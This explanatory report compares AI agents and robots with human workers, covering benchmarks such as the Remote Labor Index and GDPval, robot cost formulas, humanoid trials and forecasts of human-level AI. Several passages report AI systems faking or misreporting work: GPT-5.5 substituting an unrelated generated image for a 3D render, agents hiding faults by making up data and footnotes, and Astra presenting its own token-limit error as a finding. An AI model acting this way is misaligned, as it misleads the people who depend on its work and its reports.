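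The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The first score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 and the later 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so the model seems to have completed three of the remaining 22.

Fable 5 ranks first in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and nobody appears to have published a score for any later model. The July figure probably understates what machines can do now. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, Fable 5 scored 17.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

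Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better setups for the agents. The first agents had one hour and at most $30 per project. The latest had 24 hours, a larger budget, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Opus 4.8 had the same setup as Fable 5, apart from a smaller budget, but completed only about half as many projects, so the model matters a great deal too.

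The early agents often failed in basic ways. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The newer models' mistakes can be harder to spot. When asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of something else.

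Faked work like this makes checking expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to catch the fake, and AI systems are still bad at operating such programs.

### Office tasks

Machines do much better on OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, mostly done at a computer, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

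On 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because each company's models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Ties count for both sides, so two equally good workers who tied in a fraction t of comparisons would each score (1 + t)/2, which is more than 50%. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, just short of parity in quality. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%, well above the 57% that an equal match would give. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so experts preferred the professional's work only about 15% of the time.

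That appears to be the latest official score against people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses a different version, GDPval-AA, which compares models only with one another. Fable 5's rating on GDPval-AA is 266 points above GPT-5.5's. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it estimated that the best models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts and 100 times cheaper. Those figures include only the model's running time and fees, not the time someone spends writing the instructions, checking the result and fixing mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues also examined a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert reviews the model's work, asks for another attempt if necessary, and does the job personally if the model keeps failing. They concluded that this could still save time and money, although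 it relies on a human expert working with the model.

Checking the work eliminates most of the model's hundredfold cost advantage. The experts who graded GDPval needed more than an hour for each comparison. Suppose that checking takes an hour whoever did the work, that the expert's work is always acceptable, and that the model's is acceptable 85% of the time. By the formula for the cost of an accepted result, a seven-hour task costs eight hours of an expert's pay if the expert does it and about 1.3 hours' pay if the model does, so the expert costs about six times as much. Even if the model were free, the expert would cost less than seven times as much.

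### Why the scores are so different

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past projects, mostly by freelancers | Tasks that experts wrote for the test |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical product | Animation, 3D model, audio, web app | Document, spreadsheet, presentation |
| Standard | Meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a client would accept it | An expert likes it at least as much as a professional's work |
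| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Best published score | 15.8% | 84.9% |

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute the gap partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Length probably matters less than it seems, because agents did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon is therefore a poor description of their performance on the RLI. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

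Files and tools probably explain more. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office document, which a model can produce by writing text or code. A designer looks at the screen and adjusts what is there. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer. The RLI's agents also worked on Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they used less capable substitutes.

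In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design, while people mostly used the graphical software of their trade. An attempt by an agent took 88% less time and cost 90–96% less. But the agents' work was worse, and they often hid its faults, for example by making up data. Made-up data is expensive to catch because the person checking may have to redo part of the job.

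The two tests also set different standards. GDPval experts pick the better of two pieces of work, but a client might still reject the one they pick. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the experts chose, including whether they judged as a paying customer would or were swayed by appearances. Experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of computer work. The RLI excludes projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which AI does well. The remaining projects lean towards multimedia, which AI does badly. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on private data, specialised company software, unwritten knowledge or talking to people. It also supplies all the necessary context, and the models did worse when given less. The RLI therefore probably understates how well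 machines do computer work in general, and GDPval probably overstates it.

### High scores and a slow economy

Epoch AI's main criticism of GDPval is that GPT-5.2 matched experts on it within months of the test's release, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Epoch AI blames the design of such tests, which use tasks that are tidier and more self-contained than most jobs so that they can be graded regularly.

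Epoch's Anson Ho gave agents three of his own tasks to see how they would handle less tidy work. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Another wrote an article, but after two rounds of comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. The best attempt got the main text onto one of the sites and made up the footnotes.

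Epoch repeated the exercise in October with newer models and more kinds of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

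A machine that meets 65% of the requirements can easily fail every task. If a job has ten requirements and the machine has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. A fairly modest improvement could therefore take machines from useless to useful at a job. This has already happened with basic charts, which Epoch now partly automates. Epoch removed them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right first time.

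By itself, the slow economic effect is weak evidence against GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their rules and ways of working. Epoch's trials are stronger evidence, although they cover only one organisation, whose staff set the standard.

### The cost of the whole set

The published machine costs for the RLI are spending limits, not actual bills. The Center for AI Safety set the limits at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so that most projects would finish below them. When Fable 5 succeeds, a freelancer would have cost at least 4 times as much on a project with the average price of $600, and at least 1.3 times as much on one with the median price of $200.

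But the client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose they try Fable 5 on all 240 and hire freelancers for the 202 it fails. If the 38 successes have the average price, the client saves $22,800 in freelancer fees. The model costs $36,000 if every project reaches the spending limit, and checking all the work, at 11 minutes per project and a freelancer's hourly rate, adds about $1,000. The client would then spend about $14,000 more than by hiring freelancers for every project.

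The client would break even if Fable 5 cost about $90 per project. If it cost $50, the client would save nearly $10,000, or 7% of what freelancers would charge for the whole set. The savings would be smaller if Fable 5, like Manus, succeeded mainly on cheap projects. The six projects Manus completed were worth $287 each on average. If the projects Fable 5 completed had the same average value, it would have to cost about $40 per project for the client to break even.

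Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings by "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if the client uses the cheapest method that works for each project. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it assumes a client who always knows when to use the machine. Even for that client, a free Fable 5 would save only about 16% if its successes had the average price, because people would still have to do the other 202 projects. Its cost advantage on the 38 projects it can do could grow to a thousandfold or more without bringing a machine team closer to parity on the whole set.

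## How close are robots to matching human teams in physical work?

Robots can match people at equal cost in very few physical jobs. In warehouses that suit them, they can pick stock or unload boxes about as fast as people, but they struggle with varied work, such as cooking or cleaning a kitchen. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. The gap between matching people at any cost and matching them at equal cost is therefore wide in physical work, whereas Cunningham considers such gaps rare for software.

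### What an hour of robot work costs

To compare a robot with a worker, we need the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost = (price / useful hours + maintenance + energy + computing + supervision) / speed

The terms in the brackets are hourly costs of running the robot. Speed is the robot's output of acceptable work relative to a person's, so a robot that works at human pace but spoils half of what it makes has a speed of 0.5.

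*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the price of Figure AI's humanoid robot as $130,000 and suggests that a robot could work 20 hours a day. If it lasts three years, it works 21,900 hours, so the purchase price comes to $5.94 an hour. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that a year's maintenance costs a third of the purchase price, which adds another $5.94. Electricity adds three cents. Todd thought that running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at the prices of OpenAI's o1 model, and that this would fall about threefold a year, so after two years it would be about $1. If one person who costs $25 an hour supervises ten robots, that adds $2.50. The total is $15.41 an hour.

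The table compares this robot with a worker who also costs $25 an hour.

| How the robot works | Cost of one human hour's work | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At human speed | $15.41 | 1.6 |
| At half human speed | $30.82 | 0.8 |
| At human speed, with a full-time human helper | $40.41 | 0.6 |
| At half human speed, with a full-time human helper | $80.82 | 0.3 |
| At human speed, for one eight-hour shift on weekdays | $30.30 | 0.8 |

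The robot breaks even at 62% of human speed. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, so even the fastest of these would have a ratio of about 0.5. The rows with a helper describe a mixed team, so they couldn't count as parity whatever their ratio.

A cheaper robot can be much slower and still break even. Under the same assumptions, the $13,500 Unitree G1 costs $4.76 an hour, more than half of which is supervision. It would break even at 19% of human speed if it could do the job. But when a company showed a G1 watering plants, the robot poured water on the leaves and the floor.

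### Warehouses and factories

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat a scripted task, such as welding the same joint on every car. Rivière and Denain looked instead at robots that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do, and rated the best available machine on 14 tasks.

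| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items; inspecting things underwater |
| Pilots | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Mostly works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
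| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do well in warehouses because owners can arrange the space around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and retrieves goods, works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000, the formula gives about $40 an hour, so Stretch would have to work 1.6 times as fast as a worker paid $25 an hour to break even.

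The choice of human baseline can change these comparisons. DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, or about one every 100 seconds. Rivière and Denain put this at roughly 60% of human speed, which implies that a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin. DYNA's commercial record is more informative. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% of the work passed the quality check.

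Humanoid robots are further behind in factories. A BMW vice-president told the New York Times that the Figure robots on trial at the company's South Carolina plant were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less.

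Chinese companies report better results, but only on single steps. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from PIABOT Robotics that cut the time to tap holes in a seat-belt part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Another company, Aitu, says its robot separates pieces of one type of fabric with 97% success and could pay for itself in about 18 months. But a month earlier, Aitu's chief executive said the robot worked at only 20–30% of a person's efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

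Both of Aitu's statements could be true. At 25% of human efficiency, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work, which is five-eighths of an eight-hour shift. In 18 months it would replace about 11 months of one worker's labour, so it would pay for itself in that time if the robot and its upkeep cost less than 11 months' pay. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people. Surgical robots, too, have so far automated only single stages of surgery.

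### A ten-hour contest

On May 17, 2026, Figure AI held a live contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. They had to find the barcode on each package and place the package barcode down on a conveyor belt. After ten hours, Aime had sorted 12,924 packages, at an average of 2.79 seconds each, and the robots had sorted 12,732, at 2.83 seconds each, according to ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026). The robots briefly took the lead when Aime went to the bathroom.

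This is an improvement on the hour-long demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed in February. Figure's robot then sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, although that version of the job also required it to spread out soft packages and move items between belts.

But near-equal speed doesn't imply near-equal cost. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* reports that the robots worked in shifts, with the first swap after an hour and another more than three hours later, while Aime took legally required breaks. If one place on the line needs two robots at $130,000 each, the cost in the earlier example rises to about $28 for an hour of human-paced work, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.9. With three robots, the ratio would be about 0.6.

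Package counts also leave out mistakes. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that an expert who watched a 24-hour Figure livestream of the same kind of work saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot had knocked off the belt. She added that the robot was doing only a small part of the work of sorting packages in a real logistics centre. Figure says its robots worked autonomously, but TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers doubted it.

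If a person steers a robot remotely, the robot is a tool and the result counts as a human team's work. The buyer also pays for the operator as well as the machine. Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's $20,000 Neo was probably not acting autonomously when it watered plants. They also report that Loki Robotics' cleaning robots needed remote operators for many unusual situations. People often train a robot by steering it through a task hundreds of times, but its later work still counts as autonomous if it can then do the task alone.

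### Household work

In September 2026 Figure published results from a test in 30 homes its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

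The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. But Figure ran the test itself and had trained the robots on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. If a robot had a 56% chance of success on each chore, independent of the others, it would finish all three in a home about 18% of the time.

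Robots have completed some household tasks much sooner than expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 tasks for humanoids, which he expected to take up to a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots succeeded on about 52% of attempts at these tasks, according to Rivière and Denain, and took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door with a key.

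Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling more variation seems to need about ten times as much data. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. Slowness matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. Unreliability is a bigger problem, because if the robot fails every other time, somebody has to check the work and finish it.

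### Project Fetch

In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two randomly chosen teams of four, one with access to Anthropic's AI model Claude and one with only the internet. Each team had to connect a laptop to the dog's camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer the dog, track its position, detect the ball, and finally make the dog retrieve the ball by itself.

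The team without Claude dismissed the easiest way to connect to the dog after reading incorrect claims online, and needed a hint from the organisers. That team took 361 minutes to finish the four programming tasks that both teams completed, while the team with Claude took 181. Neither team got its dog to retrieve the ball autonomously.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. It finished the same four tasks in an average of nine minutes and 35 seconds, about 38 times as fast as the all-human team and 19 times as fast as the human team with Claude. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but didn't help with the programming.

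At $150 an hour, the all-human team's work would have cost at most $3,600, since some members spent part of the time on other tasks. Ten minutes of a supervisor's time would cost $25. If the model's fees were $20, the total would be $45, and the all-human team would have cost up to 80 times as much. An engineer who already knew this robot would have been much harder to beat.

Claude still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People using a hand-held controller could do this after some practice, because they saw when the ball went off course and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed a dog to fetch autonomously. The dog's body was therefore good enough, but Claude couldn't control it precisely. However, the manufacturer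 had already made the dog able to walk, and a test on a dog without hands can't show whether a machine could use a screwdriver.

Language models have since become much better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system built for robots. In November 2026, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks across five sets, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after a year without measurable progress.

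These gains come from tests that include simulations, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The best systems are also the most expensive. According to Playground, if the recent pace continues, the top system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, at about $12 each. That would pay a $25-an-hour worker for about 29 minutes, so a robot could succeed at a short chore and still cost far more than a worker.

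Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces an independent test of how well models adapt. Each model controls a simulated humanoid and practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice.

### How fast output could grow and prices fall

A better control program can run on every compatible robot within days, but someone has to build each robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing.

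| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the growth trend for humanoid robots because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, but growth has stayed fast so far. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be more than three times 2025's output.

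If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, the first delay would be building factories, which takes six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint and two years or more in most Western countries. The next delay would be a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of one important type each year. Each humanoid needs six, so current supply would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of them.

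Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots factories could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

Todd is much more optimistic. He compares the weight of the cars the world makes each year with the weight of a robot, and concludes that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Weight is a poor guide, because a car factory's steel doesn't supply the missing reducers. Todd acknowledges that a shortage of some part could slow production, and that growth could take much longer.

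More output should mean lower prices. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power, so after d doublings:

new price = old price × 0.8^d

A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, a $100,000 robot would end up costing about $11,000. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% per doubling, which would leave the robot at $60,000, to 40%, which would bring it down to about $600. Prices for four-legged robots are somewhat encouraging, since Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and sell basic models for about $1,600.

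Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is 9.3 doublings. If each doubling cut the price by 20%, Figure's robot would drop from $130,000 to about $16,000. In the earlier example, its hourly cost at human speed would fall from $15.41 to about $5, half of it for supervision, and the cost ratio would rise from 1.6 to 5.

Todd expects the cost of running a humanoid to fall eventually below $1 an hour, and plausibly below 20 cents. At those two costs, a human worker who costs $25 an hour would be 25 and 125 times as expensive as the robot. For the worker to be 1,000 times as expensive, the robot's total cost would have to fall to 2.5 cents an hour, which is less than Todd allows for electricity alone. Reaching that ratio would therefore require robots that work much faster than people or use much less power than Todd assumes.

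Anthropic projects far slower progress. It estimates that robots will need 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks if their prices keep falling as they have in the past. Differences in how fast output grows could explain much of the gap. If prices fall 20% each time output doubles, a tenfold fall takes about ten doublings. That is about ten years if output doubles every year, but 84 years if it grows at the rate of robotic arm output.

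### Could robots sustain an economy without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become "self-sufficient". Self-sufficient AI could keep its power plants, mines, chip factories and robots running, and keep growing, even if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

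Self-sufficiency is a different standard from parity. A robot economy could be self-sufficient even if its robots cost more than human workers once did. Robots could also be cheaper than people at 99% of tasks and still depend on people for the last 1%.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are held back mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks software is the main bottleneck, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and moves precisely. Recent evidence supports Cotra's view, at least for simple jobs. Claude's trouble with the beach ball was a control problem. Holson had expected that robots would need a sense of force to turn a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple grippers.

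Lee has a stronger argument about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back for repair. If Figure's robot ran for 140 hours a week and needed a $2,000 repair every week on top of normal maintenance, its cost would rise by $14 an hour and its ratio in the earlier example would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A ten-hour contest is too short to show how often a robot would need such repairs.

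Lee also expects that companies will usually find it cheaper to combine a specialised robot with a person who carries parts to it or fixes it. His example is a mine in Chile, where someone has to be on site for the few jobs the machines can't do. Similar jobs exist worldwide, in crawl spaces, in forests and up telephone poles, so he doubts that a few thousand people could fill the gaps. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at once. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

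Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try, but doubts that automating the remaining jobs in a chip factory would increase its output much.

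Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists to get 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots into use. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. Denain and Rivière's figures allow for a faster rollout. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2030 and doubled their output every year, they would have built more than 100 million by the end of 2033. If output stayed at 10 million a year, reaching 100 million would take until 2039.

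Cotra also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if robots developed faster or slower than they expect. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids in particular, because he sees them as the sign that machines are replacing people instead of working beside them. Cotra would also count specialised machines, and wants someone to map how many people each step of AI production still needs. Humanoid shipments are rising quickly, but HumanoidMegaHub reports that most of the recent growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, so it is weak evidence of whether the robots could run a mine.

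## When do forecasters expect machines to match human teams on all tasks?

Recent forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the 2050s. The earliest dates are for research and office work alone, and forecasts that include physical work are later. Few forecasters set a limit on what the machines can cost, so hardly any of these dates are forecasts of parity at equal cost.

### What AI researchers expected

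In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and asked 1,714 of them when they expected HLMI, or machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

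The 50% date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 13 years earlier, at 2047. The researchers surveyed were probably reacting to recent products, so a survey today might well give an even earlier date.

The 2023 survey also asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to occupations. They gave it a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. These answers are inconsistent, because if an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, with at least a 50% chance by 2047.

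Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some may have considered physical work only when they thought about jobs. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to ignore adoption.

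People asked about a particular job probably think of the parts that nobody writes down, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that the instructions are wrong. In tests, machines also do far better on GDPval's self-contained tasks than on whole freelance projects. People asked about tasks may therefore give dates that are too early for whole jobs. Asking about jobs could instead make the dates too late, if people add legal and social delays unrelated to ability. In a good survey, the same people would answer both questions and reconcile their answers.

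Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

Researchers also seem to have misjudged the order in which jobs would be automated. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last, they chose "computer and mathematical" jobs most often (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). Three years later, programming and mathematics are among the fields where machines have advanced furthest.

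### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as human labour, so a cost ratio of 0.2 would be enough.

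The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it won't happen this century lowers the experts' chance by 2050 to about 40% and moves their 50% date to the late 2050s. These adjusted figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different experts.

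The question is also about what the panel will think, and such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of mistake and had to revise its first results, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A median also doesn't show how much the panel disagrees. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

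Some of the panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam's comparison implies about nine hours for OpenAI's models later in the year.

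### When brain-sized hardware costs no more than a worker

An older way to date parity relies less on opinion. It estimates how much computing the human brain does and extrapolates prices until that much computing costs no more than a worker. If C is the hourly cost of a brain's worth of computing, W is a worker's hourly cost and computing gets cheaper by a factor g each year, then:

years to wait = log(C / W) / log(g)

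In 2015 AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they pass information internally. It estimated that matching the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and that the cost would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. A tenfold fall in cost every four years (g of about 1.78) gives nearly the same range of dates.

Cheap hardware can't match a worker without the right program. In a review of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can do roughly that many simple operations per second, and renting one costs a few dollars an hour. By this measure, hardware became cheaper than a worker years ago, but machines still can't do most workers' jobs.

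The method can also err in the other direction, because a machine with a good program may need much less computing than a brain. Cotra estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations for each token. A brain's worth of computing could then, in principle, produce 2,500 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can write.

In 2020 Cotra tried to fix the method by including the computing needed to find the program. She used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, then asked when somebody could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed this change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Estimates like hers depend heavily on growth rates, and errors in those rates compound.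 A millionfold gap takes 20 years to close if the available computing doubles every year, but ten if it quadruples.

### Forecasts by individuals and from models

Most recent forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can already do, especially in AI research. Forecasters focus on AI research because machines that could do it alone might quickly learn to do everything else.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) applied her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and mines. She defined parity as the point when a sector's machines matter more to its progress than its people do. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might already have reached it, and that parity could follow a couple of years later. The field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands,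 so she expected supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's robots need.

Ryan Greenblatt gives his own dates and Cotra's medians in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Cotra's medians were early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Greenblatt put parity in research at early 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and a broader milestone covering both AI production and winning wars at late 2034.

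Greenblatt had raised his probability for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. AI systems had completed software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the systems could easily test their work and fix mistakes. He still found their judgement poor when the right choice was less obvious, and thought it was improving more slowly than their other skills.

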